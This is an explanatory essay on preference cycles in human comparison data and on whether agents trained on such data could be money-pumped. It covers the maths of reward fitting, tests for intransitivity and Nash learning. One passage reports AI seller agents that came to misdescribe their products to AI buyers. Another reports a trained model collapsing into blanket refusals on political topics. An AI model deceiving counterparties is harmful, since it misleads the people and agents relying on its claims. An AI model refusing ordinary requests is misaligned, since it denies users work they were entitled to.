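# Can agents trained on cyclic human judgments be money-pumped?

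## Preference cycles, money pumps and agents trained on comparisons

In decision theory, a money pump is a sequence of offers, each acceptable to the agent who receives it, that leaves the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. The usual example is an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For most of the idea's seventy-year history, philosophers and economists have used it in arguments about rationality, but it now also matters in practice. Companies train AI models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and the pooled judgments of many people can be cyclic even when no single person's are. Some of the resulting models have begun to spend their users' money.

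To prefer A to B means to rank A strictly higher, so ties do not count. Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A preference cycle violates transitivity because a person or group prefers each option in some set to the next one, and the last to the first. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave three axioms for a rational ranking. The first two require preference and equality in preference to be transitive. Under the third, exactly one of three things holds for any two options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. These axioms rule out a cycle because A over B and B over C give A over C, and the third axiom then excludes C over A.

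Why accept the first axiom, though? The 1955 paper answers with a story about a Mr. S., whom a cynical department head offers a choice of three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate, because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers associate to assistant for the same reason. Between assistant and full professor the difference is $1,000, and there the money wins. Each of these judgments has a decent reason behind it. The department head then offers to move Mr. S. from assistant to associate for a small consideration, and he pays. Another $25 takes him from associate to full professor. He is walking away, well satisfied, when the department head calls him back: surely he would rather be an assistant professor, and that too can be arranged, provided... The story breaks off there.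 (Davidson and his co-authors credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.)

The complaint more basic than the lost money is that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally. A rational chooser picks an option to which he prefers no other, but whichever post Mr. S. takes, he would rather have one of the others. Davidson and colleagues accept the objection that he may have changed his mind between the first two preferences and the last. They treat a preference as a lasting disposition and each choice as evidence of it, and they would withdraw the charge of irrationality if he turned out to have changed his mind about the assistant post halfway through. Three choices that form a circle are likewise weak evidence that a software agent has cyclic preferences, although with software an investigator can at least repeat the same three choices as often as needed.

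Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the modern form of the argument. An agent with cyclic preferences prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and finally swaps B for A−, which is A minus a small fee charged by an adversary. The agent makes the last swap only if it still prefers A− to B. Gustafsson therefore assumes that whoever strictly prefers A to B will give up something, perhaps very little, to have A instead. Without this assumption, the agent could escape by never paying for anything. This version also assumes that the agent judges each offer as if it were the last. An agent that looks ahead can refuse this sequence of swaps, though not every sequence.

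Gustafsson adds that the victim must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who merely knows more doesn't show irrationality. This condition matters to philosophers, but much less to a user whose agent has ended up with the same goods and less money.

### How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

Suppose that 40% of annotators rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, 25% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B. Each annotator's ranking is transitive.

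Everyone except the B, C, A group puts A above B (75%), everyone except the C, A, B group puts B above C (65%), and everyone except the A, B, C group puts C above A (60%). So the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The preference matrix is the table of these shares, in which each cell gives the percentage of judgments that favour the row's option over the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
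| A | – | 75% | 40% |
| B | 25% | – | 65% |
| C | 60% | 35% | – |

The margin of a pair is the share for one option minus the share for the other. It is 50 points for A over B, 30 for B over C and 20 for C over A. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other option in pairwise comparison. This matrix has none, because each option loses one comparison.

This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the paradox's general form to compare training methods. With these three rankings, the majority preference is cyclic whenever each group makes up less than half of the population, so the example does not depend on exact group sizes.

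If the same people judge all three pairs and each has a consistent ranking, the weakest majority in such a cycle cannot exceed two thirds. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps A over B, B over C and C over A, since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. The three shares therefore add up to at most 200%, which is the total in the example. If all three majorities were 80%, some individual annotators would have to have cyclic preferences themselves.

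An agent that follows the majority on each pair can be money-pumped even when none of its annotators can. Suppose an adversary offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging a fee each time. An annotator who ranks the options A, B, C refuses to give up A for C. One who ranks them B, C, A refuses to give up B for A, and one who ranks them C, A, B refuses to give up C for B. Each annotator refuses one of the trades, but a majority favors each trade, so the agent accepts all three and ends up with A again, minus three fees.

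A cycle can also arise inside one head. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, retells an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing between three apartments:

- 40 m², a garden view and a 5-minute commute
- 70 m², a view of skyline, lake and woods, and a 60-minute commute
- 100 m², a view of a brick wall and a 30-minute commute

Thoma prefers the middle apartment to the small one for its size and view, the large one to the middle one for its size and commute, and the small one to the large one for its commute and view. Each winner is better on two of the three criteria, so the preferences form a cycle, as majority preferences can when three voters rank the options differently. Annotators who must weigh accuracy against tone and length are in much the same position.

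### From comparisons to an agent that spends money

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons has two stages. In the first, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, sometimes on a graded scale. As Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, developers usually reduce each judgment to a pair, with one response chosen and one rejected. They then fit a scalar reward, a single number for each response, most often with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are r(A) and r(B), the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives about 75%. In the second stage, developers adjust the policy, the trained rule that gives the probability of each response or choice in each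 situation, so that it earns a high reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. Some newer methods skip the scalar reward and work directly from how often people prefer one response to another. They look for a minimax policy, which no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons.

A money pump can take money only from an agent that can spend it, as some agents now can. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called Dots, pay with a user's card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and for now the user approves each one. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. The seller has its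 own interests and may well be a machine too. In the experiment that *Toolflation* (2026) describes, AI sellers competed for AI buyers in a market for software tools. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty, yet they rewrote their product descriptions in most rounds and came to list outputs that their tools did not contain. A money pump can work even if every offer is described accurately, because the adversary only has to know which swaps the agent will accept. The sums are still small. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded just $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

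### Three links between the data and the loss

Cyclic judgments can cost a user money only if three conditions are met: the data contain a cycle, training reproduces that cycle in the agent's own choices, and an adversary can make offers that depend on what the agent holds. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two are met.

A preference matrix estimated from a limited number of judgments can look cyclic by accident, especially where the margins are small. Even a real cycle may not be exploitable, because annotators mostly compare pieces of text, and a cycle among three poems gives an adversary nothing to sell. An adversary could exploit cycles among things an agent can hold and exchange, such as products, bookings or contract terms, or among judgments that the model extends to such things.

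An agent trained on judgments that really are cyclic can still end up with preferences that are not. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a set of majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. In the running example, reproducing the shares exactly under the Bradley–Terry formula would require A's reward to exceed B's by about 1.10, B's to exceed C's by 0.62 and C's to exceed A's by 0.41. These gaps add up to more than 2, so A's reward would have to exceed itself by that amount, which is impossible. The fitted rewards must therefore misstate at least one majority, and an agent that strictly follows them ranks the three options without a cycle. This adversary cannot pump such an agent, although its ranking will disappoint some annotators.

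The evidence on actual models is partly reassuring. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that a counterparty could extract wealth from the user of a model whose choices cycle. They had twelve language models choose between financial assets, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and found that the choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models were less consistent on other tests. Moving an asset to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a plainly inferior third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Transitivity was relatively easy in this setting, because each option had only two numbers and the trade-off between them is standard in finance textbooks. The result shows that a capable model need not cycle, but not that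 training removed a cycle, since nothing suggests that the training data contained one about assets.

A cycle in an agent's choices does not prove that its training data contained one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model whose repeated choices are cyclic may be switching between several orderings, each of them consistent. Together, these choices can form a cycle, as majority votes can in Condorcet's paradox. Someone who inspects only the annotators' judgments could miss this kind of cycle.

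A money pump also requires the right offers. Suppose an agent follows the majority on every pair in the running example and starts with A. The adversary must offer C while the agent holds A, B once it holds C, and A once it holds B. If each swap carries a $1 fee, the agent ends up with A again and is $3 poorer. A seller who can supply only B makes no sale, because the agent won't give up A for B. The adversary therefore needs to know or guess what the agent holds, have all three options on hand, and take back what it sold. Ordinary shops do little of this, although a shop that accepts returns for a restocking fee comes close. Markets where agents haggle over goods their users already own come closer still. In *Project Deal*, an Anthropic experiment from December 2025, Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf and struck 186 deals.

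The matrix records how many people prefer A to B, but not how much they would pay to get A instead of B. An adversary therefore cannot infer from a 75% majority whether the agent will accept a fee of one cent or ten dollars. That depends on how the agent has learned to weigh money against everything else.

Whether an agent stays safe from money pumps also depends on what protects it. An agent protected by transitive choices should stay protected in any market it enters. But if an agent's choices cycle and it has kept its money only because a person reviews every purchase, it loses that protection when the user starts approving purchases in advance. A spending limit would cap the loss but not prevent it.

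## Checking whether the human judgments contain real cycles

Of the three conditions for a loss, a cycle in the data is the easiest to check, provided the auditor has the raw votes, an identifier for each annotator, and a note of which answer appeared first. Some of these records may be lost before a dataset reaches training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that many prominent alignment projects reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label, so a 51% majority looks the same as a 95% one. Some curators also remove cycles on purpose. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights judgments whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model. Since a scalar reward cannot contain a cycle, this cleaning is liable to delete real cycles along with the mistakes.

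Comparison data are also sparse, and a cycle among three options can only show up if people judged all three pairs, so a proper audit usually requires new judgments. Five options make ten pairs, so collecting 100 votes on each pair, half in each display order, takes 1,000 votes. Five options are much better than three because a consistent order is less likely to arise by chance. If coin flips decided every majority, three options would still fall into a consistent order 75% of the time, but five would do so only 12% of the time.

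### Four sources of apparent cycles

In the running example, every annotator has a consistent ranking, but aggregating them produces a cyclic majority preference. An auditor can recognize this kind of cycle because it disappears when each annotator is examined separately. Pooling votes from different situations can also create a cycle. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, stress that preferences vary with the prompt, the task and the user group. If most votes on A and B came from programmers and most votes on B and C from poets, the pooled preference may be cyclic even though neither group's preference is. Splitting the votes by group and by type of prompt will expose this.

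A single person who weighs several attributes can also have cyclic preferences, like Mr. S. with his three posts. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) cites several experiments that report intransitive choices, the oldest by psychologist Amos Tversky in 1969, and notes that researchers dispute how common such choices are. A cycle of this kind remains when the auditor looks at only one annotator's judgments, and it recurs in the same direction when that annotator judges the pairs again. It should disappear if the annotator judges on one attribute at a time, such as accuracy.

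Random error looks different, because annotators who make errors contradict their own earlier votes. It does most damage where the vote is close to even, but a nearly even vote has two possible explanations. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. More votes will not separate the two, but response times might. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between tilted bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, so a slow, even vote points to a real tie more than the vote alone does. (Judging bars is a long way from judging essays, of course.)

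Display order and question wording can produce a cycle that does not reflect the annotators' preferences. Suppose three answers are equally good and 60% of annotators pick whichever they see first. If the software always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the data will contain a cycle with three 60% majorities. Reversing the display order will reverse the cycle, which shows that the order caused it. Asking "which is more helpful?" about some pairs and "which is better written?" about others can also produce a cycle. A uniform bias, such as a preference for long answers, is less of a concern because it ranks the answers consistently, and a scalar reward can represent that ranking.

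### The tests, in order

The simplest test is to count the cycles and compare their frequency with what coin flips would produce. One judgment on each of three pairs gives eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so coin flips produce a cycle in one triple out of four. Biologists use the same benchmark for animals, as in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish. The benchmark changes if the auditor discards some triples first. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, call a triple untestable when one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, since no third vote can then complete a cycle. If the auditor drops those triples and also the ones where one answer loses both of the first two comparisons, coin flips should give cycles in half of the remaining triples.

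A cycle rate below one in four does not rule out real cycles in the data. Suppose 75% of votes favour A over B, 75% favour B over C and 90% favour A over C. These rates fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, yet three independent votes, one on each pair, will form a cycle 11% of the time from noise alone. In the running example, the rate is 33% if a different annotator judges each pair and zero if one annotator judges all three.

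The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under Bradley–Terry noise, both directions are equally common, so the 11% splits evenly between them. In the running example, 29% of triples form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, which is more than eight times the 3.5% that form the reverse cycle.

The next test uses vote shares. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if at least half of judgments favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C, then at least half favour A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the share for A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two. In the running example, the shares are 75% for A over B and 65% for B over C, so the share for A over C must be at least 50% to pass the weak test and 75% to pass the strong one. It is 40%, which fails both. At 60% it would pass only the weak test, and an agent that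 followed the majority on each pair would still have a consistent ranking, so the weak test is the one that matters for money pumps. If the shares fail the strong test, a single score per option plus noise cannot reproduce them.

Confirming a cycle takes enough votes per pair to show that even its weakest majority is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 votes per pair, the weakest majority in the running example is 60 to 40, and a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time. With 20 votes per pair, it is 12 to 8, and a fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 tosses 25% of the time. An auditor who searches many triples for a cycle needs a stricter threshold, because some will look cyclic by chance.

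Finding no cycle is also weak evidence that none exists. Most tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a dataset can pass because it is small. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails and checks whether the votes rule that out. The test measures how far each triple's observed shares lie from the nearest shares that would break the condition. If the smallest of these distances exceeds 4.23, the auditor can conclude at the 5% level that the condition holds.

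Suppose 60% of votes favour A over B, 60% favour B over C and 60% favour C over A. With 100 votes per pair the statistic is 4.03, just short of the threshold, and with 110 it is 4.43, which exceeds it. The test assumes independent votes and an equal number per pair, so it suits a commissioned audit better than an ad hoc dataset.

The last comparison is with a random-utility model, in which each judgment follows from a consistent set of utilities but those utilities vary. In the narrow form, each option has one fixed score and every judgment adds noise. Under Bradley–Terry, the usual case, the log odds of a pair (the logarithm of the share of votes for one option divided by the share for the other) equal the difference between the two options' scores. The log odds around any cycle must therefore sum to zero, not to 2.12 as in the running example. To see whether a nonzero sum is more than sampling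 error, the auditor fits a Bradley–Terry model, uses it to simulate a few thousand datasets with the same number of votes on each pair, and counts how many are at least as circular as the real one.

The wide form lets the whole ranking change from person to person or from day to day. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the condition that the shares must then meet for every three options:

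P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If every annotator ranks the options without cycles, the share preferring A to B plus the share preferring B to C, minus the share preferring A to C, can be at most 1. This is equivalent to the 200% limit on a cycle's three shares. For up to five options, if the shares meet this condition for every three options, some mix of rankings without cycles can produce them. The running example is exactly at the limit, with 0.75 + 0.65 − 0.40 = 1.00. If the share for A over B were 80%, the sum would be 1.05, and at least 5% of the annotators would have to hold cyclic preferences, unless error or display order had distorted the votes.

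The running example passes this test but fails weak stochastic transitivity. The reverse can also happen. If 90% of votes favor A over B, 90% favor B over C and 55% favor A over C, the majorities form a ranking, but the sum is 1.25, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce. An auditor can use weak stochastic transitivity to check whether an agent that follows majorities would cycle, and the random-utility condition to check whether consistent people could have produced the votes.

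### Splitting the matrix into a ranking and a circle

A preference matrix can combine a ranking with a cycle. Singh and Davidov use a decomposition that splits any set of margins into a ranking part, which comes from one score per option, and a circular part, which no scores can produce. With three options, the circular part on each pair is the average margin around the cycle, which is 1/3 in the running example.

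| Pair | Margin | Circular part | Ranking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| B over C | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| C over A | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

A negative number in the last column means the second option of the pair ranks higher. The ranking part therefore puts A above C and C above B, even though 65% of annotators prefer B to C. Its scores are 0.10 for A, −0.03 for C and −0.07 for B.

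The same method works for more options if the auditor has votes on every pair. Each option's score is its average margin against all the options, counting zero against itself. The ranking part of a pair's margin is the difference between the two options' scores, and the rest is circular. With five options, the ranking part has four free numbers and the circular part has six, so the votes can contain a lot of circularity that a ranking would not show.

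The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total. In the running example, the circular part accounts for 88% of the squared margins. Using log odds instead, as Xing does, gives 86%.

Singh and Davidov emphasize that preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle. The running example has a cycle because the circular part, 0.33, is larger than either of the ranking gaps that oppose it, 0.13 and 0.03. If the ranking part were three times as large, A would lead C by 0.40 in the ranking, which is more than 0.33. The majority would then prefer A to C, and there would be no cycle even though the circular part was unchanged. An agent that followed those majorities could not be money-pumped around these three options.

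### How often cycles turn up in human preference data

The best figures on human votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. Xing started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, dropped the ties (31%), and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds, weighted by votes. In votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model, the circular part averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of the simulations were as circular as the real data (p = 0.008).

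The votes contain a small cyclic component. The best single score per model loses 0.0034 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one bit, or about 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise. The result is somewhat fragile, because the p-value rose to 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and rose further when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. The excess cyclicity was largest on coding prompts and absent on mathematical ones, but the data for each type of prompt were too sparse for a firm conclusion.

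The options here are whole models, and different users voted on different prompts, so aggregation could explain all of the excess, as Xing says. The test also does not show that any three models form a majority cycle, because it measures how badly a scalar reward fits.

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, drew sets of 64 answers from a language model and found the answer in each set with the highest average share against the rest. In 73.8% of the sets, that answer was also a Condorcet winner. The preferences in the matrix came from a learned model rather than directly from people. The paper uses three datasets, including HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of helpfulness, and does not say which one produced this figure. The other 26.2% of sets may not all be cyclic, since some may have had a Condorcet winner with a lower average share, and a set with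 a Condorcet winner can still contain a cycle among the answers below it. The figure therefore gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often people's preferences cycle.

*LFQA-HP-1M* contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% for three language models acting as judges, but no rate for people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also lists its intransitivity rates by model. Most of the human data in *LFQA-HP-1M* can't be used to calculate a rate, because at least 95% of the preferences come from forums such as Reddit, where one comment is labelled as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. Since the preferred comment always has the higher score, these labels can never form a cycle within a discussion, even if the readers' preferences did.

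Some evidence comes from models built to represent cycles. The General Preference Model gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, and compares two answers with a formula that allows cycles. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a scalar reward to it and call the result the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. They tested it on synthetic data with built-in cycles and on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. On RewardBench 2 it beat both the Bradley–Terry and the General Preference Model versions, by 1.23% with one small base model. They highlight its performance on ties, which are questions with several equally good answers. These results are a reason to try the model, but they don't measure how often human judgments contain cycles. A more flexible model can score higher for many reasons, and doing well on ties doesn't show that the model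 has found a cycle.

Cycles may be rarer in real human judgments than theory suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that majority cycles arise under mild conditions even when every person has a strict ranking, but their result assumes a particular way of drawing people's rankings at random. Real annotators agree about a great deal. For example, nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to gibberish. None of these datasets covers choices among things that an agent could buy and sell.

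### Are the people themselves cyclic?

Psychologists have argued since Tversky about whether human judgments contain real cycles, and much of the argument concerns noise. A person who chooses between the same two things 15 times will often not make the same choice every time, and a few inconsistent choices can look like a cycle. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues, classified people as intransitive with a numerical index. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticized the index for not being based on a model of choice. They reclassified the same participants with weak stochastic transitivity and with the wide random-utility model.

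Michel Regenwetter and colleagues have done much to promote that model. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in decisions. Each participant chose 15 times between each pair of five items. The patients' preferences shifted over time but stayed transitive. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that similarly found little evidence that people in general violate weak stochastic transitivity, though it found many violations of the strong version.

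Choices can pass the random-utility test and still form cyclic majorities. Suppose one person switches from day to day among the three rankings of the running example, in the same proportions. This person's choices are consistent each day and pass the test, but over a year they form the same cyclic majorities as in the example. An agent trained to make this person's most frequent choice on each pair could be money-pumped. The review by Rieskamp and colleagues is more reassuring here, because weak stochastic transitivity does rule out this pattern.

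The evidence shows that pooled votes can contain a circular part. This part was small in the one large human dataset where someone measured it, and consistent people could have produced it, so "cyclic human judgments" is a misleading phrase if it suggests confused annotators. How to remove a cycle depends on its cause. If careless voting or display order caused it, better instructions and a randomized order will help. If it comes from combining the votes of people with different preferences, more careful annotators will not remove it, and more votes will only confirm it. The developer then has to decide whose preferences the agent should follow, or use a training method that can handle the cycle.

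## What each training method does with a cycle

Suppose the three options in the running example are answers to the same prompt, and majorities favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Depending on the training method, these votes can produce an agent that nearly always gives A, one that gives C half the time, or one that revises A into C, C into B and B back into A. Only the third agent openly cycles, but the second may also cycle when someone offers it two options at a time.

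### Scalar rewards

Bradley–Terry fitting looks for the rewards that make the observed votes most likely. Each vote adds a penalty that shrinks as the winner's reward rises above the loser's:

penalty = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When the reward model fits the votes as closely as it can, each option's average win rate under the model equals its average win rate in the votes. Raising an option's reward raises its fitted win rate against every other option, so the option with the highest average win rate gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues give the full proof, which assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can score each answer independently. In voting theory, ranking options by average win rate is called the Borda rule.

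If each pair gets the same number of votes, A wins 57.5% of its comparisons, C wins 47.5% and B wins 45%. The fitted rewards are about 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B.

| Pair | Share of votes | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 58% |
| B over C | 65% | 48% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fitted order, A, C, B, removes the cycle but contradicts two of the three majorities. It agrees with 50% of all votes, no better than chance. The order A, B, C would contradict only the weakest majority, C over A, and agree with 60% of votes. Bradley–Terry fitting matches average win rates rather than maximizing agreement with individual votes.

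The second stage of training turns rewards into a policy π by maximizing

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this training stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π has moved from it. The number τ sets how strongly training pulls π back toward π_ref. The best policy gives each answer y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ). If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, then at τ = 1 the best policy gives A 40% of the time, C 31% and B 29%. At τ = 0.1 it gives A 91% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

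An agent that follows these rewards when choosing between two options takes A over C, C over B and A over B, so its choices don't form a cycle. If it samples from the policy instead, a few random choices may form a cycle, but its most frequent choices still follow a ranking because each option's probability depends on a single number.

Pásztor and colleagues trained such a policy, a small language model, on rewards for five attributes of an answer, and it collapsed into a stock refusal to discuss political topics. By their preference model, its answers still beat the original model's 59% of the time because they won on simplicity (89%) and brevity (85%), though they lost on helpfulness (32%).

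### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

The order A, C, B depends on each pair having the same number of votes. If the developer collects more votes on some pairs than on others, the fit gives those pairs more weight, and the ranking can change even though nobody has changed their mind.

| Votes collected | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| Equally many on each pair | A, C, B |
| Twice as many on B and C | A, B, C |
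| Three times as many on A and C | C, A, B |
| A quarter as many on A and B | B, C, A |

Any of the three options can come first. Pásztor and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the data leave out one pair. With no votes between A and C, the fit reproduces the other two shares exactly and predicts that 85% of people prefer A to C, when the true figure is 40%.

Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues consider them especially likely with language models, because a model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the candidates are A, B and three versions of C, with equally many votes on every pair. B is now compared with three versions of C and wins 55% of its comparisons overall, while A and each version of C win about 49%, so B comes first. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer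 must then decide what counts as close.

If the developer first reduces the votes on each pair to a majority label, the three options tie, since each wins one comparison and loses one. Swamy, Dann and colleagues point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that noise in the training data then breaks the tie arbitrarily. A scalar reward can therefore protect an agent from a money pump while giving it a ranking that few annotators would recognize.

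Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry penalty but computes an answer's reward from how much more likely the new policy is to give it than the reference policy. Each answer still has one reward number, so the ideal result on the same votes is the same policy as with a separate reward model, with no cycle. In practice, DPO can overfit more easily because nothing actively holds the policy near the reference during training.

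### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. It also depends much less on how often each pair appears in the data, since it predicts each pair's share separately. Training then looks for the policy that solves

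max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer drawn from π to one drawn from a rival policy π′. The solution is the policy with the best worst-case result. Since a rival can always copy it and tie, that result is exactly 50%, and the solution is a minimax policy.

To find it for the running example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of giving A, B and C. The policy's expected margin against a rival that always gives the same answer must not be negative, or the rival would win. It can't be positive against any answer the policy itself uses, because then the policy would beat itself. In this example the policy uses all three, so every expected margin is zero:

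- against A: 0.2c − 0.5b = 0
- against B: 0.5a − 0.3c = 0
- against C: 0.3b − 0.2a = 0

The equation for A gives c = 2.5b and the one for C gives a = 1.5b. The probabilities must add up to 1, so b = 0.2, a = 0.3 and c = 0.5.

Each option's weight matches the margin between the other two. C gets the most weight, even though A has the best average win rate, because A beats B by 50 points and C is the only option that beats A. The weights differ from the shares of annotators who rank each option first, which are 40% for A, 25% for B and 35% for C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both Nash learning and scalar rewards for not representing groups in proportion to their size.

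Munos and colleagues argue that the minimax policy at least responds smoothly to small changes in the population. If 34% of annotators rank the options A, B, C and the other two groups make up 33% each, a policy that maximizes a scalar reward always gives A. The minimax policy gives A and C 34% of the time each and B 32%.

This smoothness disappears when there are only two options. Kim and colleagues show that both methods then always pick the majority's favourite, however small the majority, if nothing pulls the policy toward a reference. For Nash learning, the choice between two options therefore depends on how the agent derives it from the three-way policy. The agent might solve the objective again for each pair, or keep its original probabilities and rescale them to the two options on offer.

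| Options on offer | Objective solved again | Original weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, always | A, 60% of the time |
| B and C | B, always | C, 71% of the time |
| A and C | C, always | C, 63% of the time |

Solving the objective again brings back the whole cycle. Rescaling gives a noisy ranking of C, then A, then B, which isn't the scalar reward's ranking either. A language model that receives an offer as a new prompt is closer to the first case if its training included offers of that kind. (Whether the random three-way policy can withstand a sequence of offers is a separate question.)

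### The pull toward a reference policy

In practice, Nash learning also penalizes each of the two policies for moving away from the reference policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition that the resulting equilibrium must meet:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(P(y beats π)/τ)

This is the formula for the scalar-reward policy with the reward replaced by the answer's win rate against the policy itself. At the pure minimax policy, all three win rates are 50%, so the formula would return the reference policy. The equilibrium therefore differs from the minimax policy unless the reference policy is also the minimax policy.

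| Strength of the pull | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| τ = 0.01 | 32% | 19% | 49% |
| τ = 0.1 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Very strong | 33% | 33% | 33% |

These figures again assume a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often. At τ = 0.1, the most common answer is A, just as under a scalar reward. Koriyama and Liang (2026) explain this similarity in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*. They prove that when preferences are nearly transitive, the first step of Nash learning from the reference policy approximates the scalar-reward solution, and the circular part of the preferences begins to matter only at the second step. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's training method how much of the cycle its answers reflect, unless the developer also reports the strength of the pull. Pásztor and colleagues tried three strengths in their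 experiments and chose the weakest, 0.001.

### Self-play

Swamy and colleagues prove that training one policy against itself is enough to find a minimax policy. This avoids training two policies against each other, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. If A beats B by some margin, B loses to A by the same margin, so two players who start with the same policy and learn in the same way will always have the same policy. Their method, self-play preference optimization, draws several answers from one policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each answer by the share of comparisons it wins.

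Suppose the policy in the running example starts by giving all three answers equally often. A wins 55% of the time against this policy, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, while C wins 48% and B 47%. Training therefore makes A more common. Once the policy mostly gives A, C has the highest win rate, and once it mostly gives C, B does. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium like this. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the policies over training approaches a minimax policy, but their guarantee does not cover the final policy, so a developer who keeps only the last checkpoint may get an agent that heavily favors one answer.

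Munos and colleagues address this with Nash-MD, which trains the policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the game that includes the pull toward the initial policy. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every answer, which a language model does not do.

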